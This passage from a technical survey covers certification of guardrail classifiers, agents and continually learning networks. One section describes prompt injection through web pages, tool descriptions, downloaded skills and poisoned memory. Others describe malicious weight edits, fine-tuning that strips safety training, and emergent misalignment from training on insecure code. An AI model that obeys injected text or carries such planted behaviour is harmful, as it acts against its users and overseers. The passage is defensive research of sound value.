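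The competition's language task, safeNLP, comes from this work. Ladner and colleagues report that the two best tools verified 418 of its 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, which may not be the embedding of any sentence. A 30-dimensional box has about a billion corners, but only 17 sentences are known to lie in a box built from one sentence and 16 variants. The counts of 418 and 662 therefore do not show how many real questions the classifier labels correctly or incorrectly.

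### Proofs about the last layer of a guardrail

Many companies use guardrail classifiers, separate networks that read prompts or responses and block those with a high harm score. Developers usually test guardrails by trying to get harmful text past them. Kezins and colleagues instead looked for a proof that a guardrail blocks a whole class of harmful text. They trained three guardrails based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

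Each guardrail turns the text into a long list of numbers x. Its final step, the classification head, computes a score σ(w·x + b), where w and b are fixed and σ is an increasing function with values between 0 and 1. The proof covers only this head. The researchers ran known harmful texts through the network, recorded x for each, and drew a tight box around the results. Interval bounds give the exact lowest score in the box because the head contains only one weighted sum. If that score is above the threshold, the head flags every point in the box.

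For example, a guardrail head with w = (2, −1), b = 0 and a threshold of 0.5 blocks two harmful texts at (1, 0) and (2, 3), which score 0.88 and 0.73. The smallest box around them also contains the corner (1, 3), which scores only 0.27. The proof fails because of this corner, even if no text ever maps to it.

The harmful texts were 10,000 toxic exchanges from Toxigen, a dataset of machine-generated hate speech, so toxicity was the only category of harm with regions to verify. Kezins and colleagues list privacy violations, help with self-harm, and misuse of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials among the categories with none. Even for toxicity, every arrangement of boxes contained a counterexample and so failed verification, for all three guardrails and at every threshold tested.

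Their conclusion that all three guardrails have safety holes is true, because some of the 10,000 toxic exchanges scored far below the thresholds. But running the guardrails on those exchanges reveals the same holes. Any box that includes a mislabeled exchange must fail, so the boxes add little evidence. The other counterexamples may be like the corner (1, 3), and we can't turn them back into text to find out.

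The researchers also fitted a bell-shaped distribution, or a mixture of several, to the toxic exchanges and calculated the share of that distribution above the threshold. The table compares this certified share with each guardrail's performance on 100 toxic and 100 harmless test exchanges. BERT and GPT-2 each have a balanced threshold and a lower, more cautious one, while for Llama the two are the same.

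| Guardrail | Threshold | Toxic blocked | Harmless blocked | Certified share | Lowest score of a toxic exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 6 | 55% | 0.070 |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100 | 59 | 100% | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 25 | 90% | 0.002 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100 | 83 | 98% | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 | 3 | 80% | 0.003 |

At a threshold of 0.13, the BERT guardrail has a certified share of 100 percent after rounding, but at least one toxic exchange scored 0.070 and would get through. The guardrail also blocks 59 of the 100 harmless exchanges at that threshold. Llama performed best on the test exchanges but has a lower certified share than GPT-2. The certified shares are exact for the fitted distributions, but these results suggest that the distributions describe the guardrails' actual inputs poorly.

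A successful proof would also have covered less than it seems. When Kezins and colleagues built a single box for Llama from 9,900 toxic exchanges, it contained only 23 of the 100 they had held back. The proof begins at x, so it doesn't limit how far a change in wording can move x. Establishing that limit would require verifying the rest of the transformer, which is not yet feasible for models of this size.

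### Web pages, tool results and memory as input

Unlike a chatbot, which gets most of its input from the user, an agent collects much of its input itself. It may search the web, read email, query a database, and store notes for later tasks. The resulting text enters its context, which is the text the model uses to compute its next action. We can write that action as π(x, m), where x is the user's request and m is everything else in the context. A certificate for requests near x with m fixed gives no information about π(x, m′), the action for the same request with different surrounding text.

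An agent's behavior can change while its weights stay the same. Suppose a shopping agent normally asks before buying anything, but a note in its memory now records that the user has approved all purchases under $500. The agent may then respond to the same request by buying at once. This is the intended behavior if the user did approve the purchases. But if the note came from a misleading web page, the agent has become unsafe in a way that checking its weights could not detect.

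*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the problem to language models' failure to reliably separate trusted instructions from other text in their context. Text that exploits this failure is called prompt injection. The paper cites a 2024 study that tested 30 tool-using agents on 1,054 cases. Injected text succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent based on GPT-4. Later defenses, including training models to give trusted instructions more weight, reduce the risk. However, studies of these defenses use different agents, attacks and measures of success, and the paper concludes that the defenses have not produced a general solution.

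*PACE* (2026) notes that injected text can also reach an agent through the descriptions of its tools, through "skills" that users download from marketplaces, and through poisoned memory. Such text can influence the agent's plan before the agent calls any tools. Memory also lets the effect last. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) cites one attack that plants memories through ordinary queries and another that uses records of past experience to compromise an agent persistently.

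None of the text certificates above transfers easily to this setting. Erase-and-check is designed for harmful requests that the filter would flag without the added text. With prompt injection, the user's request is harmless and the added text causes the harm, so erasing that text leaves a prompt the filter should accept. The added text may also look harmless by itself, since "send the file to this address" is a normal instruction when it comes from the user.

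A limit on the number of edits does not help much either, because someone who controls a web page can write all of it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible notes of 100 tokens. The agent also reads the page correctly. The attacker has changed the page itself, as the Go player who beat KataGo changed the board, so a guarantee against errors in observation does not apply.

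### What certificates for tool-using agents cover

Researchers have begun to certify narrower parts of an agent's behavior, such as its choice of tool. According to *CAGE* (2026), a 2025 method called ToolCert gives certified lower bounds on how accurately an agent selects tools when an attacker writes some of the tool descriptions. These bounds cover only tool selection, so an agent that picks the right payment tool can still enter the wrong amount or pay the wrong person.

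A certificate for a single tool choice weakens over a task with many choices. If it guarantees the right tool with probability 0.95 each time, the union bound gives no guarantee that all the choices in a twenty-choice task are right. The errors are seldom independent, because a misleading tool description stays in the context and can affect every later step. An error saved to memory can also affect later tasks, which a certificate for the current task does not cover.

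*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies tool choice against a different attacker, one who tampers with the training data. The method divides 50,000 training examples into 500 parts, so each example can influence only one part's vote on which tool to call. If nearly all 500 votes agree, an attacker has to corrupt about 250 parts to change the result. In the median test case, the certificate holds unless the attacker poisons at least 249 examples, or 0.5 percent of the data.

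The agent chose the correct tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent before this training. A lighter version that trained only the last three layers reached 54 percent. The guarantee is strong for its purpose and, according to the paper, is the first certified guarantee for an agent system. However, it concerns how the agent learned to choose tools and does not limit what a web page or a stored note can make the trained agent do.

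Tool results are easier to certify when they have a fixed format. *CAGE* concerns whether to authorize an agent's action when such results are uncertain. If a tool returns an account balance, for example, an interval is a sensible perturbation set. Suppose an agent may approve a payment only if the balance is at least $100, and the reported balance may be off by up to $5. A rule that requires a reported balance of at least $105 is safe for every permitted error. This argument depends on the tool returning a number with a known error limit, which a web page or an email doesn't have.

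Another approach checks each action just before it takes effect, regardless of the text that led to it. *PACE* checks tool calls at the last point where software can still stop them. Its certified version rechecks the final call, but the tested version also permits certain repairs and restores some options that the certified version would keep blocked. The proof and the test results therefore apply to different configurations, and an engineer who deployed the tested version could not rely on the proof.

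## What a weight update does to a certificate, and what re-checking costs

The agents in the last section could start behaving differently while their weights stayed the same. Many agents also keep learning after deployment, which changes their weights. A certificate covers only the weights that the verifier checked. The network may still have the certified property after an update, but to know that it does, an engineer has to either run the verifier again or show that the change was too small to break the property.

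### How much change a certificate can absorb

Suppose a controller computes the score w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is safe when the score is above 0. With weights w = (1, 1) and input x = (1, 2), the score is 3. If each input value may be off by at most 1, x₁ lies between 0 and 2 and x₂ between 1 and 3. The lowest possible score is then 0 + 1 = 1, so the certificate holds with a margin of 1.

Now let training move each weight by up to d. A simple way to extend the certificate is to bound the two kinds of error separately. The input error can lower the score by at most 2. The weight change can lower it by at most d times each input, and since the inputs can be as large as 2 and 3, that comes to 5d. The guaranteed score is then

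3 − 2 − 5d = 1 − 5d,

which is positive only for d below 0.2.

This bound is too loose because it subtracts two errors that can't both be at their largest. The input error is largest when the inputs are at their lowest, 0 and 1, and the weight error is largest when they are at their highest, 2 and 3. As long as d is below 1, both weights stay positive, so the worst inputs are still 0 and 1. The lowest score is therefore (1 − d)·0 + (1 − d)·1 = 1 − d, and the certificate still holds for any change with d below 1, which is five times the change that the separate bounds allow.

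A larger update may break the certificate, and the score at the original input gives little indication of whether it has. If training moves the weights to (4, −0.5), the score at the original input, (1, 2), is still 3. But the score at (0, 3), which is also in the perturbation set, is now −1.5, so the certificate no longer holds.

### Margins in deep networks

In a deep network, a change to one layer alters the inputs of every later layer, and the effects of changes to several layers multiply. Consider a chain of ten units, each of which multiplies its input by a weight of 1. If one weight may change by up to 0.1, the final output lies between 0.9 and 1.1 times the input. If all ten may change by up to 0.1, it lies between 0.35 and 2.59 times the input.

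*Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (Weng, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) computes how far the weights can move before a classifier might change its label. When only one layer changes, the values that enter it stay the same, so its sums depend linearly on its weights. The method then carries linear bounds through the remaining layers, much as CROWN does for changed inputs, and searches for the largest distance d that it can prove safe. When several layers change, it uses interval bounds. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) instead takes the size of the weight change as given and bounds how much the gap between two labels' scores can shrink.

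The margin that Weng and colleagues compute applies only to the original input, not to the perturbation set around it. An agent with noisy sensors needs a proof that covers changes to the weights and the input at once, as in the example above.

Zubair, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ModelStar*, get tighter results by representing weight changes as variables. With the input fixed at (1, 2), the example's score becomes

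3 + α₁ + 2α₂, with α₁ and α₂ between −d and d.

If several units in later layers depend on α₁, the verifier can account for this shared dependence. The description of the altered layer's output is exact when only that layer changes and the input is fixed. If the input also varies, the score contains products of weight changes and input errors. If several layers change, it contains products of different weight changes. In either case, the method has to enclose the possible outputs in a larger set.

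In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested ModelStar on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 256 to 1,024 units. They let every weight in one layer change by up to 0.2 percent of that layer's weight range, about the rounding error from storing the weights in 8 bits. For one of the later layers, ModelStar proved that 69 of 100 images would keep the right label, while Weng and colleagues' method proved this for 13. The other 31 may also keep the right label, but ModelStar's bounds were too loose to show it.

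A margin of this size suits a one-time compression better than continued learning. If a layer's weights range from −0.5 to 0.5, a margin of 0.2 percent allows a change of 0.002. In an experiment on a learning motion predictor, described below, the weights changed by up to about 0.0005 per step. Weights that kept moving in the same direction at that rate would reach the limit in four steps. Training also usually changes every layer at once, and Tumlin and colleagues note that ModelStar becomes much slower when several layers, or one wide layer, are altered.

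### What retraining does in practice

An update that leaves accuracy unchanged may still invalidate certificates. The digit classifiers that Le and Cao trained with different random seeds had similar accuracy but differed greatly in how certifiable they were. Le and Cao also trained ten networks to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. Accuracy varied across these networks with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. At a radius of 0.0009, the verifier certified an average of 39.1 percent of the test images, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points.

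The networks differ little in accuracy partly because Le and Cao stopped training each one once it reached a set accuracy. But an engineer might use the same test to decide whether a retrained network is ready to replace the old one. The experiment shows that matching the old network's accuracy is no evidence that the new one has kept its certificates. It doesn't measure how many certificates a small update would break, because a new seed changes all the weights.

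Re-checking a small sample of inputs may not be enough either. Le and Cao split their 100 test images into two halves and compared each network's number of certified images in the two. The correlation between halves was at least 0.97 for the digits, but fell to 0.31 at one radius for the Mars pictures. There, a network that did well on one half often did no better than the others on the second.

Smaller updates can also invalidate certificates. In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) trained 42 collision-avoidance networks that provably recommend a turn when an intruder is directly ahead. They then briefly retrained each network on situations where it should not recommend a turn. Average accuracy fell only from 89.6 to 89.3 percent, but five of the networks lost the proved property.

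More certificates were lost when the new data differed more from the old. Pham and Sun trained a classifier on the digits 0 to 4, certified it on 25 images at a radius of 0.01, and then added units and trained it on the digits 5 to 9. None of the 25 certificates still held. Accuracy on all ten digits was 46.9 percent, about what a network would score if it recognized only the new ones. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting. A classifier of small photographs also lost all 25 of its certificates.

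An update can also be malicious. Weng and colleagues describe attacks that slightly alter the weights of a single layer so that the network mislabels chosen images but labels other images as before. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss such a change.

Language models that generate text have no whole-network certificates for an update to invalidate, but further training can weaken their safety training. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions also weakened the safeguards, though less severely. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 percent of the time on selected questions unrelated to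 code. Testing only its coding after this update would have missed the wider change.

### Re-checking a changed network

When an update exceeds the known margin, the engineer has to run the verifier again. A complete verifier spends much of its time splitting the problem into cases by branch-and-bound. The old and new networks often behave similarly, so the cases that worked for the old network are likely to work for the new one.

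*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee et al., 2023) presents IVAN, which records the splits from the old proof as a tree. For the new network, it starts with the final cases in that tree instead of the undivided problem. It also removes splits that did little to tighten the bounds and prioritizes those that helped most. In a small example, an ordinary verifier computes nine bounds. Reusing the old tree reduces this to five, and also removing an unhelpful split reduces it to three.

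IVAN reuses only the tree of cases and recomputes every bound with the new weights, so an outdated tree can waste time but cannot lead to a false proof. Other methods reuse facts about the network itself, which may no longer be true after an update. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher et al., 2022) saves work when the range of values inside a network for one perturbation set lies within the range already verified for another. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses combinations of cases that an earlier proof ruled out. Both methods are designed for a fixed network. After an update, they could speed up the new proofs, but only once they had collected new facts about the new weights.

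Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks with weights rounded to 16 or 8 bits. In the best case, IVAN reduced verification time from 75.54 to 1.73 seconds, a 43-fold speedup, by cutting a tree of 345 nodes to 28. The average speedup was 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for the ACAS Xu networks. Hard problems gained more, while easy ones sometimes took slightly longer with IVAN than without it.

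These tests did not include weights changed by learning. In the closest substitute, Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random. IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast as starting over when the changes were 2 percent. At 10 percent, it was slower on four of the five networks because the old splits no longer suited the changed networks. Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2 percent test alters a network more than fine-tuning usually does, so IVAN might do better on real updates than these figures suggest.

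They also prove a limit on changes to the last layer within which the old tree is guaranteed to work. For a single score, this limit is the proved margin divided by the greatest possible length of the layer's input vector. In the opening example, the margin is 1 and the longest input vector is (2, 3), with a length of about 3.6, so the weights can move by a Euclidean distance of up to about 0.28. The exact limit is 1, so the formula is safe but conservative, like the separate error bounds.

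### Checking a network while it learns

Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, re-verify a network as it learns. In their main example, the network predicts human movement, which a robot working near people needs to do. It has 100 units in each hidden layer and uses a person's last three velocities to predict the next three. The verifier has to prove that the predicted speeds and accelerations stay within reasonable limits. At each of 100 time steps, the network learns from its error, and the verifier checks it again.

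Wei and Liu save time by reusing the old division of the inputs into 250 regions and by using an interval network, in which each weight is a range instead of a number. A proof about the interval network covers every ordinary network whose weights lie within those ranges, so the program doesn't need new bounds until a weight leaves its range. It then builds another interval network around the current weights.

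In the opening example, an interval network with both weights between 0.5 and 1.5 guarantees a score of at least 0.5, which is the exact worst case for d = 0.5. In deeper networks, wide ranges make the bounds much looser, so Wei and Liu used ranges only five times as large as the biggest change in a single step.

The table gives average times per learning step.

| Network and update | Full check | Keeping the regions | Also using an interval network |
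|---|---|---|---|
| Motion predictor, all layers | 11.55 s | 3.90 s | 0.43 s |
| Motion predictor, last layer only | 11.40 s | 3.94 s | 0.38 s |
| Image classifier, all layers | 74.77 s | 24.26 s | 7.79 s |

When only the last layer changed, the verifier could also reuse its results for the earlier layers, which reduced its time on the motion predictor to 0.12 seconds. Faster learning makes the interval network less useful because the weights leave their ranges sooner. It has little effect on the time saved by keeping the regions.

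When all layers changed, a full check proved the property for about 93.7 percent of the permitted inputs, and the fastest method proved it for 93.1 percent. To guarantee the property for the whole set, an engineer would have to divide the remaining regions further, which would take longer, or handle them another way.

### Training the new network to keep its certificates

Faster checking does not help if the update has made the property false. Pham and Sun's method, certified continual learning, therefore uses the old certificates during training. Each certificate stores a range for every unit in the network. A program checks the certificate by confirming that values within one layer's ranges always produce values within the next layer's ranges, and that the final ranges guarantee the required output.

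Before retraining, the method draws a few inputs from each certified set, labels them with the old network and adds them to the new training data. During training, it adds a penalty when these inputs push units outside their stored ranges. Afterward, it checks the certificates. If a check fails, it runs the verifier again, and if that also fails, it tries to repair the network.

The usual repair is to change a unit's offset. Suppose a unit's stored range is 0 to 5, but after training its weighted sum lies between 2 and 6 before the offset is added. Any offset from −2 to −1 keeps the unit in range. If the sum instead lies between 1 and 7, no offset will work, because the sum varies by 6 and the range is only 5 wide. The method then looks for wider ranges that still guarantee the final property. One collision-avoidance network required this step, and the repair lowered its accuracy from 86.2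 to 85.2 percent.

Pham and Sun compared several ways to retrain a network. Each entry below gives the number of certified properties that survived retraining, followed by the network's accuracy afterward. The census network predicts income, and its certificates guarantee that changing a person's recorded gender does not change the prediction.

| Task | Certified before | Ordinary retraining | With 20% of the old data | Guided by certificates | Guided, with 20% of the old data |
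|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 42 | 37; 89.3% | 42; 90.8% | 42; 89.4% | 42; 90.7% |
| Digits | 25 | 0; 46.9% | 23; 93.0% | 25; 74.7% | 25; 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0; 37.0% | 4; 46.8% | 25; 33.0% | 25; 39.8% |
| Census | 10 | 10; 81.9% | 10; 84.1% | 10; 82.6% | 10; 84.1% |

Certificate-guided retraining kept every property and added little training time, taking 73 seconds instead of 72 for the digits. Most of the benefit came from the added samples, which by themselves preserved every property except one in collision avoidance. The samples only make a property likely to hold, so proving it still requires a check after retraining.

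Keeping the certificates can reduce what the network learns. On CIFAR-10, with some of the old data available, guided retraining was 7 points less accurate than retraining without the certificates. The gap was 12 points in another experiment, where the network learned two new classes in each of four rounds. Pham and Sun acknowledge that old certificates and new data may eventually conflict, in which case the engineer has to train a new network.

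The digit classifier in that experiment shows how little a preserved certificate can cover. The network first learned the digits 0 and 1, and Pham and Sun certified it on 25 images of them. It then learned the other digits two at a time, without any of the old data. After four rounds, all 25 certificates were still valid, but the network's accuracy was zero on the digits 2 to 7, which no certificate protected.

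### Whether checking can keep pace with learning

If Wei and Liu's motion predictor updated its weights ten times a second, it would go through about 115 updates during one full check and about four during the fastest check of all its layers, at the speeds they measured. If only the last layer changed, checking would take 0.12 seconds, still slightly longer than the 0.1 seconds between updates. At the same update rate, the image classifier would go through 78 updates during its fastest check.

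The motion predictor's average of 0.43 seconds per step would be fast enough for one update per second, but some steps take much longer. Most need almost no calculation because the weights are still in their ranges. The slow steps are those that build a new interval network. If building one takes about as long as the 3.9-second check without one, the average implies a new interval network roughly every nine steps. Wei and Liu propose computing the next one in the background while the current one is still valid.

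The work also grows with the number of certificates. If an agent relies on 1,000 certificates that each take 2 seconds to prove, a full check on one machine would take 33 minutes. IVAN's average speedup would reduce this to 14 minutes, but a learner making ten updates a second would make more than 8,000 updates in those 14 minutes. Newer hardware and several machines would help, but large networks can need far more than 2 seconds per certificate, and some checks are inconclusive.

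An engineer can avoid this race by letting the agent act with the last verified weights while a separate copy learns. The copy replaces the old network only after it passes every check. Slow verification then delays improvements but does not leave the agent running unverified weights. Certificate-guided training helps because it makes the copy more likely to pass. This arrangement is less useful when the agent has to adapt quickly. If a robot's motion predictor is adapting to how one person walks, that person may have left before the verifier approves the update.

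## Regions of weights certified in advance

A verifier can prove a property in advance for every weight setting in some region. Training can then change the weights within that region without waiting for the verifier after each update. The methods below never let the weights leave the region. Wei and Liu's interval networks rely on the same kind of proof, but their weights can leave, and the program then has to build a new region.

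### A box of safe weights

The controller from the last section computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is safe when the score is above 0. Its input is (1, 2), and each value may be off by at most 1. If both weights lie between 0.1 and 1.9, the lowest possible score is 0.1, so every controller with weights in this box is safe.

Suppose training on new data again proposes the unsafe weights (4, −0.5). Projection replaces them with the nearest point in the region. For a box, it moves each weight that is outside its limits to the nearest limit, which gives (1.9, 0.1). The projected weights are safe regardless of the training method and data, even if an attacker chose all the new data. The guarantee no longer applies if someone can skip the projection.

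The box could be much larger. This controller is safe whenever w₂ and 2w₁ + w₂ are both positive, so the engineer could allow all weights with w₁ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≥ 0.1. Projection would then give (4, 0.1), which is much closer to the proposal. Another safe box allows w₁ ≥ −0.4 but requires w₂ ≥ 0.9. Neither box contains the other, because the safe region has a slanted edge where 2w₁ + w₂ = 0, and allowing a more negative w₁ requires a higher minimum for w₂. Which box is better depends on what the controller has to learn next.

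### InterContiNet

*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to networks that learn a series of tasks without storing the old data. Its method, InterContiNet, gives each weight an interval with a center and a radius, and the intervals together define a box. After each task, the method searches for a box in which every weight setting still performs that task well. Each new box must lie inside the previous one, so later training cannot undo an earlier guarantee. The researchers chose boxes because they are easy to intersect, whereas finding the overlap of good regions of arbitrary shape is NP-hard.

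InterContiNet bounds accuracy over a box by using interval bound propagation with ranges for the weights instead of the inputs. For each training image, it computes the lowest score the right label could get and the highest score each wrong label could get. If the right label's lowest score is above every wrong label's highest score, every network in the box labels that image correctly. The share of such images is the guaranteed accuracy.

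For each task, the program first trains the centers in the usual way, using a formula that keeps them inside the previous box. It then makes each radius as large as that box allows and shrinks the radii until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy. On pictures of clothing, the network labeled 95.3 percent of the first task's images correctly, so a fraction of 95 percent guaranteed that its accuracy on them would never fall below about 90.5 percent. With a fraction of 5 percent, the guarantee was almost useless. Actual accuracy on the first task still stayed above 90 percent throughout the later tasks, so the worst network in a box can evidently be much worse than the ones training produces.

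The table shows average accuracy after five tasks, each with two image classes. In some tests the network was told which task an image came from. In others it wasn't, and had to choose either between the same two labels for every task or among all ten classes.

| Images | Test | Ordinary training | Best method without a guarantee | InterContiNet | All data at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Task given | 96.27% | 97.03% | 98.93% | 99.74% |
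| Digits | Two labels | 64.58% | 84.41% | 77.77% | 99.03% |
| Digits | Ten classes | 19.01% | 49.37% | 40.73% | 98.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | Task given | 64.74% | 93.03% | 72.64% | 93.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two labels | 69.22% | 76.97% | 69.48% | 90.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ten classes | 15.56% | 17.38% | 19.07% | 82.72% |

InterContiNet performed about as well as other methods that limit changes to the weights, so by that standard its guarantee did not hurt performance much. But in the harder tests it was far less accurate than a network trained on all the data at once, and a guarantee that limits forgetting does not help much if the network cannot learn the later tasks.

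Wołczyk and colleagues also acknowledge that they compute the guarantees on training images, so accuracy on new images could be lower. The method cannot handle batch normalization, a common network component, because later training will unpredictably change the running statistics that batch normalization uses. After enough tasks, the box could shrink until no learning is possible.

### Locally invariant domains

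Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, separate the search for a safe region from the training method. Let φ(θ, x, y) be 1 if a network with weights θ gives input x a label other than the correct label y, and 0 otherwise. A connected region T that contains the current weights is a locally invariant domain if

for all θ′ in T, the average of φ(θ′, x, y) is at most δ.

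The average is over all the inputs the task might produce. With δ = 0.1, every network in T must be at least 90 percent accurate on the task. A region that contains only the current weights may satisfy the definition, but it allows no learning, so the researchers look for the largest region they can certify.

This specification is weaker in one respect than a local robustness certificate, because it limits the average error rather than the output for every input in a perturbation set. The definition allows other choices of φ. To certify robustness throughout the region, a verifier would have to use ranges for both the weights and the inputs, as in the controller example, and its bounds would usually be looser.

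The search for a large box is a primal-dual optimization. The program looks for the box that maximizes

size of T + λ(δ − upper bound on the average error in T),

where λ acts as a price for exceeding the error limit. While the bound is above δ, λ rises and pushes the box to shrink. Once the bound is below δ, λ falls and the box can grow again. Accuracy changes in jumps, which makes it hard to optimize, so the search uses the probability that the network assigns to the right label. The program then checks the finished box using actual accuracy. Interval bounds for one input take at most about four times as much computation as running the network on it.

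In one experiment, the boxes that allowed the best learning on the next task appeared early in the search, although it was still finding larger boxes after 1,000 steps. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the search widens the ranges of weights that hardly affect the output and leaves the decisive weights almost fixed. Similarly, raising the upper limit on w₁ makes the controller's box larger but doesn't help the controller learn a task that needs a smaller w₂. The program therefore saves several boxes during the search and certifies each one. It can then project an update onto the nearest box, or onto the one that gives the best result on the new data.

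With several tasks, the weights must stay in the intersection of the tasks' regions. If a weight can be between 0.1 and 1.9 for one task and between 1.5 and 2.4 for another, it must stay between 1.5 and 1.9. The intersection always contains the current weights, but each new task can only make it smaller. An engineer who has kept some of the old data can instead compute a new region around the current weights for all the tasks together, which may leave the weights more room to change.

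### What a finite sample can certify

Nobody can test a network on every input a task might produce, so the verifier checks a sample. For each example, it determines whether every network in the box gives the right label. Because this is a single yes-or-no result for the whole box, one statistical correction covers all the weight settings in it. Hoeffding's inequality gives the correction for N independent examples and a permitted failure probability β:

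√(ln(1/β) / (2N)).

With N = 1,000 and 95 percent confidence, β is 0.05 and the correction is √(3.00/2,000), or about 0.039. If 95 percent of the sample passes, the engineer can claim an accuracy of at least 91.1 percent for every network in the box. Reducing the correction to 0.01 would take about 15,000 examples. With 1,000 examples, this method cannot certify an error rate below 3.9 percent even if every example passes, so it is poorly suited to bounding the risk of rare disasters.

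The correction is larger when the engineer makes several claims. For five tasks, a combined confidence of 95 percent requires a failure probability of 0.01 for each, which raises the correction to 0.048. The correction also rises, to 0.051, when the program chooses among ten saved boxes that it checked on the same sample.

Hoeffding's inequality also requires the examples to be independent of the box. If the search widens a box until just before too many examples fail, the box is fitted to those examples, and new ones may fail more often. A search using only one example could find an enormous box in which that example always gets the right label but almost all others get the wrong one.

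Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say that the evaluation examples must be held out during training, but the algorithm in their appendix gives the same data to the training program and to the search for the box. A certificate produced that way is true of the sample, but the correction does not extend it to new inputs. Holding examples out of training is also not enough if the search then uses them. The engineer can easily fix this by splitting the held-out data, using one part to find the box, and checking the finished box once on the other.

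### How much the network can still learn

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional layers and one final layer on five pairs of handwritten digits. Its average accuracy was competitive with that of methods that offer no guarantee. InterContiNet's boxes often collapsed, and it was very sensitive to its settings, with learning rates ranging from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰. Their method took 43 seconds to learn two tasks, including 13 to compute the region, compared with 70 seconds for InterContiNet and 16 for ordinary training.

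Learning the first task can make later learning difficult. After learning only two digits, the network confidently assigns one of those two labels to every picture, so its weights may have to move a long way before it predicts a third digit. The researchers reduced this problem by penalizing confident answers to random noise during the first task.

Using data from the next task helped much more. In the test with all ten labels, a network confined to an ordinary region reached an accuracy of only 0.20 on its second task. The researchers then used a small amount of data from that task to estimate how important each weight would be for it. They fixed the least important 82.5 percent and looked for a region in which the others could move. Accuracy rose to 0.73, though it varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.18. Without data from the second task, the best accuracy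 was 0.39, achieved by fixing the 5 percent of weights most important for the first task.

Fixing some weights lets the others change more, because all the weights share one margin. Suppose a score has a margin of 1 and depends on 1,000 weights, each multiplied by an input of 1. If all the weights can change, each can change by at most 0.001. If 825 are fixed, the other 175 can each change by up to 0.0057. But when the researchers fixed 95 percent of the weights, accuracy on the second task fell below 0.10, because too few weights were left to learn it.

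The tests on larger models left out the hardest case, in which the whole model can change. For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained a full ResNet18 image classifier on the first task, then updated only its final linear layer, which their appendix describes as a small multilayer head. For text, they trained a linear classifier on fixed embeddings from existing language models. Interval bounds are exact when the box covers only one linear layer and the input is fixed, so these experiments do not show how loose the bounds would be in the harder case.

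Some text classifiers learned to detect hate speech in one dataset and then trained on five others. Others learned to judge sentiment in English and then in other languages. The method certified useful minimum accuracies on the original data, and accuracy on the new data sometimes matched that of an uncertified method. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe this as evidence that guarantees of preserved alignment are possible for systems built on language models. This holds for a classifier attached to a fixed language model, but the experiments do not cover fine-tuning that changes how a model writes or acts, such as the training on insecure code described earlier.

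### SafeAdapt

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) extends locally invariant domains to reinforcement learning. It uses a list of every critical state, meaning a state in which at least one action could lead directly to an unsafe state, along with all the safe actions in each. A fixed sample of observations would be unsuitable because a policy that changes its actions also changes which states it visits. The method then looks for a box of weights in which the policy chooses a safe action in every critical state.

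This guarantees safety over whole trajectories. If the agent starts in a safe state, its next action is safe, either because every action there is safe or because the state is on the list and the policy chooses correctly. The next state is therefore safe, and the same argument applies to it. The safe states thus form a forward invariant set for every policy in the box. The proof does not depend on a sample, so it needs no statistical correction.

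The search needs a condition it can optimize. The policy gives each action a probability, and the agent takes the most probable one. SafeAdapt adds up the probabilities of the safe actions in each critical state. If M actions are safe and their total probability is above M/(1 + M), the most probable action must be safe.

In a state with two safe actions, the threshold for their total probability is 2/3. If the total is above 2/3, at least one safe action has a probability above 1/3. The unsafe actions together have less than 1/3, so no unsafe action can be the most probable. The threshold cannot be lower in general. If the safe actions each have probability 0.33 and an unsafe one has 0.34, the safe total is 0.66, but the agent takes the unsafe action.

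Below the threshold, a higher total does not always mean a safer policy. Anisimov and colleagues compare two policies, again with the two safe actions listed first:

| Policy | Probabilities | Safe total | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.15, 0.40 | 0.60 | Safe |
| B | 0.38, 0.23, 0.39 | 0.61 | Unsafe |

A training program that only raised the safe total could therefore turn policy A into policy B. Policy A also shows that the condition can reject a safe policy. SafeAdapt reduces this problem by sharpening the probabilities, which makes the most probable action more probable without changing which action that is. If we raise policy A's probabilities to the tenth power and rescale them to add up to 1, the safe total becomes about 0.76, and the policy passes.

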